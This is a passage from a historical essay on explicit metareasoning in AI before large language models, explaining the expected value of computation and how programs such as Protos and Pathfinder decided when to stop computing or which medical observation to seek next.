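# Why explicit metareasoning stayed rare in deployed AI systems before large language models

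## What explicit metareasoning is, and who proposed building it

Explicit metareasoning is an artificial intelligence (AI) technique in which a program estimates, while it runs, whether more computation is worth the time and other resources it would use, and then continues or stops accordingly. A driver about to leave for the airport makes a similar choice when she decides whether to take the route she knows or spend a few minutes looking for a quicker one. Looking is worthwhile only if it has a good enough chance of saving more time than it uses.

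A program that plans a trip does two kinds of work. Base-level computation works on the problem itself, such as calculating the travel time of each route. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. In the late 1980s, Eric Horvitz at Stanford, and separately Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley, based metareasoning on decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Both groups soon had working prototypes, but few products adopted the method in the decades before large language models. The reasons are relevant to a wider dispute about whether economic competition turns AI tools, which return information for people to act on, into systems that direct their own computation.

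### The value of a computation

A computation is worth doing when it can be expected to improve the decision by more than it costs. The difference is the value of computation. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, his doctoral dissertation, calls it the expected value of computation, or EVC. With his symbols slightly simplified, it is

EVC = Σ p(π′) · u(π′) − u(π) − c(t)

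In this formula, π is the result the program already has, and t is the extra time under consideration. Nobody can know in advance what result the program will have after that time, so π′ stands for each possible result, p(π′) for its probability, and Σ for the sum over all of them. The function u gives the value of acting on a result, ignoring the time taken to get it, and c(t) is the value lost by delaying the action by t.

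Suppose the program has calculated that the driver's usual route takes 40 minutes. It has only half finished timing the back road, and past trips suggest that the full calculation will give either 25 or 65 minutes, with equal probability. If she left now, she would take the usual route, since the back road averages 45 minutes. If the program finishes the calculation, she has an equal chance of a 25-minute trip on the back road or a 40-minute trip on the usual route, for an average of 32.5 minutes, which saves 7.5. She should wait if the calculation takes 2 minutes, because its value is then 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 minutes, but go now if it takes 10, because its value is then −2.5.

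If the back road instead takes either 45 minutes or 65, the driver will take her usual route whatever the calculation shows. The calculation would tell her a good deal about the back road, but its benefit is zero, so its value is negative even if it takes only ten seconds. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists the same two cases in which computing is pointless, when the time it takes outweighs the gain and when the result cannot change the decision.

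Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) sets out a two-step procedure that follows from the formula. The program keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then takes the action that looks best.

Many methods give a rough answer early and improve it as they run, so a program can choose when to stop. Horvitz calls this flexible computation, and other researchers call such methods anytime algorithms. *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Lesser, 1993) describes one that plans a salesman's round trip through a list of cities. It quickly builds a tour, then repeatedly picks two links at random and swaps them if that improves the tour. A user can interrupt it at any moment and take the best tour so far. A performance profile describes how the result of such an algorithm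 improves with computation time.

When the profile is a smooth curve, the best stopping time can be found with calculus. In an example of Horvitz's, quality rises as 1 − e^(−kt), quickly at first and then more slowly, while each second of delay reduces the result's value by a fixed amount C. The program should stop when the gain from one more second equals C, which happens at t = ln(k/C)/k. With k = 0.1 and C = 0.02, that is about 16 seconds. Doubling C shortens it to about 9 seconds, and once C reaches k the program should act at once. Horvitz noted that programs rarely have such simple curves, which is why the general formula needs probabilities.

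Making the estimate also takes time. Horvitz compared this metareasoning overhead, the time and memory spent on deciding what to compute, to a tax on the base-level problem. If the controller needs half a minute to work out the driver's sums, she gains 5 minutes instead of 5.5 when the calculation is worth doing. When it is not, she loses half a minute finding out that she should already have left. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how best to divide time between metareasoning and the base-level problem. The controller is also a computation, so it might in principle need a controller of its own, leading to a regress. Horvitz's practical answer was to make the controller require so little computation, ideally just a formula that the program can evaluate at once, that controlling it would save almost nothing.

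A common way to reduce the overhead is the single-step assumption, which values each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Hay, Russell and colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that this assumption never makes a program compute when it should stop. But it tends to make the program stop too early, because changing its choice of action often takes more than one piece of evidence.

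A small example based on their model shows how. One option has a known value of 0.7. Another has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its estimated value is 0.5. One successful simulation raises that estimate only to 2/3, so no single simulation can change the choice, and a controller that looks one step ahead stops. But two successes in a row, which happen one time in three, raise the estimate to 0.75. If each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the payoff, then running one, and a second only if the first succeeds, subtracts 0.0075 on average and raises the expected value of the chosen option by about 0.0167.

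Hay and colleagues also found that an ideal controller performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information is worth 7.5 minutes to the driver, so if each computation takes 2 minutes, an ideal controller averages fewer than four. This limit applies only to the average. In some problems a single run can go on for any length of time, though longer runs are increasingly unlikely.

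### From Good and Matheson to the two research programmes

The idea predates the prototypes by a generation. The British statistician I. J. Good gave a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 and published it as *Rational Decisions* (1952). *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) credits that paper with distinguishing Type I rationality, which follows decision theory whatever the reasoning costs, from Type II rationality, which takes the cost of reasoning into account. Hay and colleagues date the term Type II to after 1968. In 1968 Good proposed that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine according to how much examining each one could be expected to improve its move.

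In the same year, Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, reached much the same idea through decision analysis, in which consultants build a formal model of a client's choice. Matheson, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed formulating the client's decision first, then treating each possible calculation about it as something the client might or might not want to buy. The analyst evaluates the candidate procedures and picks the most economic one. Hay and colleagues note that Matheson borrowed from Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information, published two years earlier. Howard later became Horvitz's principal adviser at Stanford.

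Horvitz was working in a medical computing group. Many people accepted probability and utility theory as the right account of deciding under uncertainty, but an exact calculation could take longer than a patient could wait. His colleague Gregory Cooper had shown that probabilistic inference in belief networks, the graphs of linked causes and symptoms that the group used, is NP-hard, which means that in the worst case the known methods need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many AI researchers had already set decision theory aside because it required too much computation, and followed the economist Herbert Simon in looking for procedures that find a good enough answer.

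In 1987, Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* proposed keeping decision theory and also applying it to the choice of how to calculate and for how long. Horvitz accepted that under time pressure a crude method can have a higher expected value than a full analysis, and wrote that scarce resources "can convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". But he wanted to use the theory to determine when a crude method was better, because he worried that settling for good enough might cause large losses in medicine. He set out to build systems that could pick the best approximation for each case and stop it at the right moment. This work led to Protos, a program that weighs further inference against immediate treatment.

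Horvitz's published expectations for Protos were modest. His dissertation presents it as a prototype of controllers that "may someday find application" in expert systems, automatic control and autonomous agents. His larger hope was to find a general method, and he tried the same analysis on tasks as ordinary as sorting a file of records.

Russell and Wefald, at Berkeley, had a broader ambition. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they treated each step of a game program's search as a decision with its own expected value, and built MGSS*, which picks its search steps that way in the board game Othello. The National Science Foundation (1989) gave Berkeley $302,014 for three years of the work, and its project summary named robot motion planning as the next application after games. The summary described an architecture in which decision theory would govern every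 part of decision-making, including the control of reasoning, for agents able to act in real time.

Russell and Wefald's *Do the Right Thing* (1991), published after Wefald's death, went further and proposed a new foundation for AI, in which rationality is a property of a program running on a finite machine over its whole working life, rather than of each individual decision. Writing about Othello in 1990, Russell predicted that metareasoning would be much more effective in more complex games such as Go, where players have many more moves and a program gains more by ignoring most of them.

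The grant summary also warns that metalevel reasoning often takes a lot of computation, and that a system can make up for this only by compiling the results so that it can reuse them on many later problems. The project therefore included a study of compilation, so the 1989 research plan already took account of the objection that controllers take too much computation to run.

### Explicit controllers, compiled rules and fixed policies

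Because of compilation, we need to distinguish explicit metareasoning from ways of controlling computation that use less computation themselves. Suppose the driver's calculation takes 2 minutes on half of her trips and 10 minutes on the other half, and its benefit is always 7.5 minutes. A program that always finishes the calculation follows a fixed policy, which means it does the same amount or order of computation whatever the problem. It saves her an average of 1.5 minutes a trip, because she gains 5.5 minutes when the calculation is quick and loses 2.5 when it is slow.

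Ideal control would finish only the quick calculations and save 2.75 minutes a trip. The metareasoning gap is how much better ideal control could do than a simple baseline. If the baseline is the fixed policy of always computing, the gap is 1.25 minutes. An explicit controller with half a minute of overhead on every trip would save 2.25 minutes, which closes part of the gap. With 1.25 minutes of overhead, it would do no better than always computing.

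Alternatively, an engineer might notice before shipping the program that the slow calculations all come from large maps, and add a line of code that skips the calculation when the map exceeds a certain size. This is a compiled control rule, which is a threshold, table or learned rule that is fixed before the program runs and varies the effort per problem with almost no extra computation. Here it saves nearly all of the 2.75 minutes, because map size is enough to decide whether to skip the calculation. When the value of computing depends on details that no simple feature reveals, the rule will misjudge some cases that an explicit controller would get right. Horvitz described the tradeoff in similar terms, with compiled policies giving up the best treatment of each problem in return for a decent average response across a large class of them.

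MGSS* is an example of explicit metareasoning because it computes the expected benefit of each candidate search step during the game. Its usual opponent follows a fixed search policy. Hay and colleagues write that classical game programs explore moves in a fixed order to a set depth, and may examine hopeless or entirely predictable lines as deeply as the ones that matter. These programs prune branches that cannot affect the result, but they do not calculate whether a relevant branch is worth the time to search.

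Shlomo Zilberstein's work with Russell in the early 1990s, described in Garvey and Lesser's survey, is an example of a compiled control rule. Zilberstein considered programs made of several anytime algorithms, each feeding its result to the next. In a robot, one part might interpret the camera image and another use that interpretation to plan a path. Given each part's performance profile and a total time limit, his compiler works out beforehand how many seconds each part should get. The finished program follows that allocation without deciding as it runs whether further computation is worth the time. Different time limits call for different allocations, so a set of compiled versions amounts to a table indexed by the time available.

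Zilberstein stayed within the programme in doing this. Furcy (1999), summarising the second chapter of *Do the Right Thing*, reports that Russell and Wefald wanted agents to use several forms of decision-making, from full decision-theoretic deliberation to rules that match directly on what the agent perceives, both for the base-level problem and for the control of reasoning. A quick rule could supply a default, and a more precise one could override it if time allowed. Horvitz likewise distinguished metareasoning in real time from metareasoning at design time, and expected some problems to favour the second. A product that runs on compiled rules is therefore consistent with the theory and in a sense carries out part of it, but it does not support the stronger expectation that programs would calculate in each case whether further reasoning was worthwhile.

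Some systems are close to the boundary between explicit metareasoning and compiled control. Russell's 1990 version of the Othello program looks up several probability distributions in tables he prepared in advance, because computing them during play would take too long. It still counts as explicit, because it combines those tables with the current position to estimate what the next step is worth. A program that compares one measured quantity with a preset threshold has a compiled control rule, even if its designers used the EVC formula to choose the threshold.

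### What counts as deployed

A system is deployed when people other than its developers use it routinely. An Othello program that plays only its author's test matches is not deployed, however well it plays, and neither is a medical program that has only worked through sample cases on a researcher's computer. A medical program that a single hospital relied on every day would count, however few people used it and whether or not anyone sold it.

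A search of the published record will tend to miss deployed metareasoning. Researchers publish their prototypes, but companies have little reason to describe how their products divide up processor time, and a controller inside proprietary software may leave no public trace. Compiled rules are at least as easy to miss, since few people write a paper about a threshold in a product. The lack of reported deployments is still some evidence that explicit metareasoning was rare, because its inventors had good reason to announce any product that used their method, as a claim of commercial use would have helped them win grants and students. Open-source programs give the firmest evidence, because anyone can read the code and see whether it estimates the value of the next computation or only checks a limit.

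## Protos: deciding when to stop computing and treat a patient

A 75-year-old woman in an intensive-care unit suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have only mild respiratory distress, or she may be in respiratory failure, in which abnormal levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood can stop the heart. If she is in failure, a delay in putting her on a mechanical ventilator could kill her. But using the ventilator unnecessarily could also harm her, because a patient with severe lung disease may take a long time to come off it, and a long hospital stay puts her at risk of dying from an infection such as pneumonia.

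Horvitz and colleagues invented this patient to explain Protos, the program Horvitz built at Stanford to test explicit metareasoning. Protos estimated the probability of respiratory failure from a patient's symptoms and measurements. A complete calculation could take almost half an hour on the group's computer, so every few seconds the program had to decide whether to keep calculating or recommend a treatment.

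### The treatment threshold

The ventilator decision has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the patient is in failure and whether the doctor ventilates her. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 that measures how good it is. In his example, leaving a patient alone when she is not in failure has a utility of 1.0, and ventilating her needlessly has 0.7. If she is in failure, ventilating her has a utility of 0.4, and leaving her untreated has 0.05.

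Such numbers come from asking people to imagine being in the situation and having access to a treatment that would instantly either undo the emergency or kill them painlessly. The greatest risk of death a person would accept measures how bad the situation is. If that risk is 60 percent, the situation has a utility of 0.4.

Let p be the probability that the patient is in failure. The expected utility of ventilating her is 0.4p + 0.7(1 − p), and the expected utility of not doing so is 0.05p + 1.0(1 − p). The two are equal at the treatment threshold, p* = 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. The doctor should ventilate the patient if p is above p* and hold off if it is below.

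The program therefore only needs to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on. A probability of 0.05 leads to the same decision as 0.30.

Delay raises the treatment threshold, p*. Horvitz assumed that ventilating a patient in respiratory failure does less good the longer she has gone without treatment, until it is no better than leaving her untreated. If the utility of ventilation falls from 0.4 to 0.2, p* rises from 0.46 to 0.67. A patient with a 55 percent probability of failure should therefore go on the ventilator at the start, but not some minutes later if the program is still calculating and the probability is unchanged.

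*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) measures this loss in micromorts. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. Geoffrey Rutledge, an emergency physician, estimated how many micromorts a patient incurs with each second of delay. He also supplied rules for adjusting the rate to the patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, so that Protos could use a higher rate for more urgent patients.

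### Bounds that narrow with time

Protos calculated probabilities with a belief network. The 1989 experiments used ALARM, a network built by Ingo Beinlich, a physician, and his colleagues. Its 37 nodes stand for medical conditions such as heart failure, equipment faults such as a kinked breathing tube, and measurements such as blood pressure. An arc from one node to another means the first affects the probability of the second, and a table at each node gives the size of the effect. When a doctor enters the measurements, an inference algorithm calculates the probabilities of the conditions that could explain them.

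This is quick when only one path connects any two nodes, because the time then grows in proportion to the number of nodes. But ALARM has loops. For example, heart failure and low blood volume both affect how full the heart gets and how much blood it pumps with each beat. A simple algorithm that passes evidence along the arcs would therefore count some of it twice.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl got around this with the method of conditioning, which fixes the values of a few nodes to break every loop, then solves the simpler network that remains. It repeats this for every combination of values the fixed nodes could take and averages the answers, weighting each combination by its probability. In ALARM, Horvitz and colleagues could break all the loops by fixing five nodes, which had 144 combinations of values. Each combination took about 12 seconds to solve, so a complete calculation would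 take about 29 minutes.

Horvitz, Jaap Suermondt and Gregory Cooper turned this into a flexible computation called bounded conditioning. The program first updates the probability, or weight, of each combination using the measurements. It then solves the subproblems in order of weight, heaviest first, and after each one calculates the highest and lowest values the final answer could still have.

Suppose the heaviest combination has a weight of 0.6, and the probability of respiratory failure under it is one third. That subproblem contributes 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 to the final answer. The unsolved combinations have a total weight of 0.4, so they add between 0, if failure is impossible under all of them, and 0.4, if it is certain under all of them. The final answer must therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.6. Solving a second subproblem with a weight of 0.2 would halve this range, whatever its answer.

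The bounds narrow quickly when a few combinations account for most of the probability. In a typical ALARM calculation on a computer with a 17 MHz processor, Horvitz and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, or every three subproblems. After 72 seconds the gap was about a quarter of its original size, and the full calculation still had more than 27 minutes to run.

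### Checking whether to continue

Before solving each subproblem, Protos checked the expected value of computation (EVC). If the EVC was positive, the program solved the subproblem and narrowed the bounds. Once the EVC was zero or negative, it stopped and recommended whichever treatment was better at the midpoint of the bounds.

The distance between the bounds equals the total weight of the unsolved combinations, so Protos could calculate in advance how much solving the next subproblem would narrow the bounds. It could not predict where the narrower bounds would fall, so Horvitz assumed that every position inside the current bounds was equally likely. With that assumption, the expected value of computation (EVC) reduces to a formula that takes almost no time to evaluate. Protos counted its metareasoning time as part of the delay in treatment.

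To illustrate the check, take the bounds of 0.2 and 0.6, and suppose for simplicity that p* is fixed at 0.5 and that ventilating the patient is better than waiting by 100 × (p − 0.5) units. The midpoint of the bounds is 0.4, which is below p*, so a program that stopped now would recommend waiting.

Solving the next subproblem halves the width of the bounds to 0.2. The new midpoint could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, never above the threshold, so solving this subproblem alone cannot change the recommendation and has no benefit.

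If the one after it has a weight of 0.1, solving both leaves the bounds only 0.1 apart, with a midpoint anywhere from 0.25 to 0.55. The midpoint has a one in six chance of being above 0.5. When it is, it exceeds 0.5 by an average of 0.025, which makes ventilating better by an average of 2.5 units. The expected benefit is 2.5/6, or about 0.42 units.

Completing the calculation would give an exact probability between 0.2 and 0.6. There is a one in four chance that it will exceed 0.5. When it does, it will exceed it by 0.05 on average, which is worth 5 units, so the expected benefit of completing the calculation is 1.25 units.

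All three figures leave out the harm from delay. If the delay from each subproblem harms the patient by 0.1 units, the next subproblem has an EVC of −0.1, and a controller that looks only one subproblem ahead will stop. It should continue, because the next two together have an EVC of 0.42 − 0.2 = 0.22. The single-step assumption tends to produce this error, and Horvitz observed it in an ALARM case. Protos stopped at 89 seconds, when the EVC fell to zero, although the EVC would have been positive again at 120 seconds.

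He had already added a partial remedy. When the next subproblem was not worth solving by itself, Protos could calculate the value of solving the next two, the next three, and so on up to a set limit. If any of these values was positive, it solved one more subproblem and checked again. In the 89-second case, the second rise was beyond the limit.

Horvitz also proposed a different stopping rule for cases in which the alternative to treatment is to hold off. The program would keep computing even when the EVC was zero, unless the midpoint was above p*. This rule would keep the program in the ventilator example from stopping too soon. Stopping too soon matters more when the doctor must choose between two treatments and commit to one.

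Horvitz acknowledged that the assumption about where the bounds fall is inconsistent with another part of the calculation, which treats every value between the current bounds as equally likely. If narrower bounds are equally likely to fall anywhere inside the current ones, the final probability is more likely to be near the middle than near the edges. The EVC figures are therefore approximations, even if the utilities are exact.

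### How much the control was worth

In their first experiments, Horvitz and colleagues found that the bounds could pass the treatment threshold well before the calculation was complete. Horvitz's dissertation also estimates how much patients would gain. He ran Protos on a series of cases, then completed each calculation to get the exact probability. He used that probability to score the treatment Protos had recommended, taking into account when it made the recommendation, and did the same for a program that always completes the calculation.

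In the first case, a patient has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause is either a loss of blood volume or a failure of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Volume loss is treated with fluids and heart failure with a drug that removes fluid, so the wrong choice could be fatal. Protos solved one of 108 subproblems, stopped after 9 seconds and recommended fluids. The complete calculation took 865 seconds and led to the same recommendation. Because the patient was getting worse in the meantime, acting on Protos's answer had an expected utility of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the complete calculation.

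Horvitz also considered a simpler rule, which stops as soon as both bounds are on the same side of p*. Further computation then can't change the recommendation unless delay moves the threshold. The rule is close to a compiled control rule because it never estimates the value of solving the next subproblem. The table shows Protos's gain in utility over both alternatives in the nine cases he compares, including cases from two other belief networks, VentPlan, with 31 nodes, and DxNet, with 81.

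| Case | Gain over complete calculation | Gain over threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| ALARM, first patient model | 0.06 | 0 |
| ALARM, second | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| ALARM, third | 0.02 | 0 |
| VentPlan, first | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| VentPlan, second | 0.05 | 0 |
| VentPlan, third | 0 | 0 |
| DxNet, first | 0.51 | 0 |
| DxNet, second | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DxNet, third | 0.16 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are cases in which Protos stopped because a bound had crossed the threshold, which is also when the simpler rule would have stopped. On average, Protos gained about 0.10 over the complete calculation but only 0.01 over the threshold rule, so nearly all the benefit came from being able to stop early and very little from calculating the EVC. Horvitz chose the nine cases as illustrations, so we can't estimate from them how large the difference would be in a real intensive-care unit. He also saw advantages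 in the EVC that these comparisons do not measure, such as choosing between inference algorithms.

Horvitz acknowledged that the conditions favoured the method. He had assumed higher stakes and faster losses than doctors face in most medical situations, because otherwise there would have been little reason to hurry. Physicians usually have more time to gather information and think. His largest dependable networks for urgent care were "not complex enough to exercise the full power" of the method. He thought his rates of loss better suited a machine that had to act very quickly without human involvement, such as one that keeps an injured patient's vital functions stable or coordinates a factory.

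Changing the utilities could reverse Protos's recommendation, which was another problem for a doctor who might rely on the program. In the second ALARM case, Protos recommended fluids after 89 seconds. Horvitz then doubled the rate at which delay reduced the benefit of treating heart failure, without changing the measurements. Protos now ran for 113 seconds and recommended the opposite therapy, treating heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge also found that making a case more urgent sometimes made the program compute for longer, because the rising threshold stayed between the converging bounds. The EVC could also be positive at every step while the patient's expected utility kept falling.

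In other cases, greater urgency made Protos stop sooner. For a patient with either congestive heart failure or low blood volume, it ran for 115 seconds. When the researchers entered a much lower blood pressure, which made heart failure more urgent under Rutledge's rules, Protos stopped after 30 seconds and made the same recommendation.

### Exact inference in a quarter of a second

The comparison with a complete calculation also depends on how long that calculation takes, and bounded conditioning was a slow way to finish one. In 1988 the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a faster exact method. It gathers the nodes of a network into overlapping groups, called cliques, and arranges them in a tree. Each clique has a table with one number for every combination of its nodes' values. Because the tree has no loops, the program can update every table by passing results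 up the tree and back down, instead of solving the whole network again for each of 144 combinations. The computation time depends mainly on the size of the largest clique.

ALARM suits this method well, since few of its nodes have many parents. *Ergo* (Beinlich and Herskovits, 1990) described a program for building belief networks that used a version of the algorithm. For ALARM, the tables held only 1,440 numbers. After one new measurement, the program updated the probabilities of all 37 nodes in about 250 milliseconds, and further measurements could only make it faster.

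They ran it on a Macintosh II, a desktop computer with a 16 MHz processor of the same type used in the Protos experiments. The complete calculation, which took Protos about 29 minutes, ran about 7,000 times faster on this similar hardware. Better programming may explain some of the speedup, since Horvitz reported that engineering work had roughly doubled the speed of solving his own subproblems, but most of it must come from the algorithm.

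Exact inference on ALARM is so fast that a controller could save almost nothing by stopping it early. In the first patient case above, a delay of 865 seconds reduced the expected utility by 0.06. If the loss was spread evenly over that time, a delay of a quarter of a second would reduce it by about 0.00002. Even Protos's 9 seconds would be wasted, and the metareasoning gap is close to zero.

Horvitz and Rutledge acknowledged in 1991 that the clique-tree method and several others could solve their networks faster than bounded conditioning could finish. They kept bounded conditioning because its bounds narrowed steadily and predictably, which made it good for studying how computation and delay interact. They argued that a slow approximation could still be more useful than a faster exact method if it settled the decision in its first few seconds. That is true only when the exact method takes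 longer than that, and for ALARM it did not. They expected the real benefits to come with larger networks, such as QMR-DT, which their colleagues were building for internal medicine. Since exact inference is NP-hard, some networks will always be too difficult to solve completely.

Faster processors have since shrunk the original problem further. By clock speed alone, a 4 GHz processor would finish the quarter-second calculation in about a millisecond, and all 144 of Protos's subproblems in about seven seconds. The real gains are probably larger, because modern processors also do more per clock cycle. *Active Tuples-based Scheme for Bounding Posterior Beliefs* (2014) describes exact inference in ALARM as easy even with conditioning, the method Protos was designed to interrupt. *How long, O Bayesian network, will I sample thee?* (2018) reports that exact inference was almost instantaneous on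 one of the largest networks in a public collection.

Researchers still use ALARM, but as a standard test of other algorithms. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025), a paper on learning the structure of networks from data, uses five test networks. ALARM is the smallest, and the largest has 441 nodes.

### From timing the computation to timing the treatment

Protos remained a prototype. Its cases were invented, the physician who supplied the utilities was on the research team, and neither the dissertation nor the 1991 paper reports that any hospital used it or planned to.

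Horvitz continued to study the effects of delay in medicine. In *Time-Critical Action* (1997), Horvitz, by then at Microsoft, and Adam Seiver, of the critical-care service at Stanford's medical school, applied time-dependent utility to accident victims. They wanted to help paramedics decide which patients to move first, because trauma experts are rarely at the scene. They asked trauma surgeons to estimate how the chance of survival falls with delay for each main type of injury. They then used a belief network to calculate the probability of each type from signs that a paramedic could observe.

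The two results combine into the expected cost of delayed action, which is the expected utility of the best action now minus the expected utility of the best action after a delay. Suppose one patient has a 10 percent chance of bleeding inside the skull, and an hour's delay would reduce the chance of surviving such a bleed from 80 to 50 percent. Waiting an hour lowers that patient's probability of survival by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Another patient has a 60 percent chance of an injury for which the same delay would reduce survival from 95 to 93 percent, so waiting lowers the probability of survival by 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. The ambulance should take the first patient, although the second is much more likely to have a treatable injury.

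One of the paper's examples is an unconscious motorcyclist. The most likely diagnosis is a severe, permanent brain injury, for which speed makes little difference, but a 10 percent chance of bleeding inside the skull is the reason to move him quickly.

Horvitz and Seiver adapted the calculation to uncertain travel times and to the choice between treating a patient at the scene and leaving at once. They modelled treatment at the scene as subtracting some minutes from the effective duration of the injury but adding the minutes the treatment takes. If giving fluids offsets ten minutes of bleeding but takes fifteen, the ambulance should leave without giving them.

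None of these formulas includes the program's computing time, which was negligible next to ambulance and road delays of minutes or hours. The program estimated the value of acting sooner, but it had no need to estimate the value of computing for longer. Horvitz and Seiver called the system experimental and discussed live traffic reports and hospital capacity as possible features of a real-world version. They did not report any use by ambulance crews.

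## Pathfinder and Vista: decision support that reached its users

Two other programs from Horvitz's circle got further than Protos. Pathfinder helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes, and a commercial version called Intellipath went on sale in 1988. Vista managed the screens of flight controllers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines, and entered service at Mission Control in Houston in 1993. Both programs made decision-theoretic calculations while they ran, mainly to help people decide what to look at or what to do. Their own computation needed much less control, and simple rules were enough to limit it.

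### How Pathfinder chose the next question

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope and report a diagnosis to the treating doctors. Lymph nodes are among the hardest tissues to read. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists changed the general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases up to 65 percent of the time. A patient with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, may die if the pathologist reports mononucleosis, and a patient with mononucleosis may go through painful, unnecessary cancer treatment after the opposite mistake.

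David Heckerman, Horvitz and others at Stanford began Pathfinder in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a lymph-node specialist at the University of Southern California. The user enters features of the tissue, and the program calculates the probability of each of more than 60 diseases. If asked, it also lists the features most worth checking next. In one published session, the pathologist reports three facts about the follicles (round clusters of cells), one of which is that they fill more than 90 percent of the tissue. Pathfinder recommends looking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. The pathologist finds many, which leaves the early phase of AIDS as the only possible disease.

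The first version of Pathfinder followed if-then rules and asked its questions in a fixed order. Nathwani found it frustrating because many of the questions were irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration. The team then tried choosing the question whose answer would reduce uncertainty the most. That method treats all tests as equally expensive and all diseases as equally serious (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989, *Update on the Pathfinder Project*), so confusing two mild infections would count as much as missing a cancer.

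The team solved this by calculating the value of information, which has the same formula as the value of computation but applies it to an observation.

Suppose a patient has either a viral infection or cat-scratch disease, which antibiotics can cure, and the probability of cat-scratch disease is 10 percent. Unnecessary antibiotics are as bad as 5 micromorts, and leaving cat-scratch disease untreated is as bad as 20. Diagnosing a virus has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 micromorts, and diagnosing cat-scratch disease has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so a virus is the better diagnosis for now.

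Suppose a feature appears in 80 percent of cat-scratch cases and 10 percent of viral ones. The pathologist will find it 17 percent of the time, and finding it raises the probability of cat-scratch disease to 47 percent. Changing the diagnosis then reduces the expected loss from 9.4 micromorts to 2.6. If the feature is absent, the diagnosis stays the same and looking for it gains nothing. The expected value of looking is therefore 0.17 × 6.8, or about 1.15 micromorts.

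Pathfinder could compare this with the cost of a test because Nathwani had said he would pay about $20 to avoid one micromort. At that rate the observation is worth $23. Pathfinder would recommend it if it only required another look through the microscope, but not if it required a $50 test.

An ideal program would compare whole strategies, such as checking one feature and then choosing a second according to the result. With n features left to check, there are more than 2ⁿ strategies, which for 100 features is more than 10³⁰. Pathfinder instead valued each feature as if the pathologist would diagnose immediately after seeing it. This is the single-step assumption applied to observations, and it has the same weakness.

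Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett introduced this shortcut in 1968 and found that it reduced the accuracy of their program for diagnosing congenital heart disease only slightly. Heckerman and colleagues had not tested how it affected Pathfinder's accuracy, but Nathwani was almost always impressed by the program's questions.

The program could also suggest that no further observation was worth its cost, although the pathologist made the final decision about when to stop. Pathfinder did not recommend a diagnosis, because the best diagnosis could change with the patient's preferences and the utilities in the program were Nathwani's own. Its choice of questions depended much less on the utilities. In an informal test, the team replaced them with a crude scale that counted only confusions between benign and malignant diseases, and the recommended questions were often similar.

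### How long the inference took

Pathfinder's belief network had one disease node, with 63 possible values, and more than 100 feature nodes. The team used the clique-tree method, the exact algorithm that made early stopping pointless on ALARM. *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System* (Suermondt, Cooper and Heckerman, about 1990, put online in 2013) calls the method's speed on Pathfinder "satisfactory" but gives no times in seconds.

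ALARM provides a rough estimate of Pathfinder's update time. Its tables held 1,440 numbers and took a quarter of a second to update on a Macintosh II. Pathfinder's network had about 75,000 probabilities, roughly 50 times as many. If the time grew in proportion, an update on the same machine would have taken more than ten seconds. A pathologist would notice that delay, but needs time to examine the tissue between entries anyway.

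Suermondt and colleagues did make the program faster. Almost every clique included the disease node, which made the tables large, so they took that node out and solved the rest of the network separately for each of the 63 diseases. Once the disease is fixed, the network splits into separate pieces, and the program can skip every piece that has no new evidence. The smaller tables alone would not save work, since each is about 63 times smaller but the program must go through the network 63 times.

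On average across 20 cases, the new method took 53 percent as long as the old one. Nine cases took about 11 percent as long, and the other eleven took about 87 percent because they included evidence in the largest piece, which has 29 features.

This rule skips work that cannot change the answer and always finishes the rest, so it controls computation without weighing the benefit of more computation against the time it takes. Bounded conditioning, Horvitz's stoppable algorithm, came from the same laboratory, and Suermondt and colleagues discussed using it to drop very unlikely diseases from the calculation. They warned that the program might drop the correct disease if it looked unlikely at first, and the method would save time only when all the new evidence belonged to a single clique. They left the idea for future work.

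The single-step assumption reduced computation far more than any of this, and Pathfinder could not have chosen questions without it. But the designers adopted it in advance for every case, so the program did not have to decide how far ahead to look while it ran.

### What the evaluations found

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions of the program. Pathfinder 1 assumed that features are independent once the disease is known, while Pathfinder 2 used the belief network to represent dependencies among them. A community pathologist entered the features she saw in 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. Nathwani then rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them.

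| Measure | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani's average rating | 7.99 | 8.94 |
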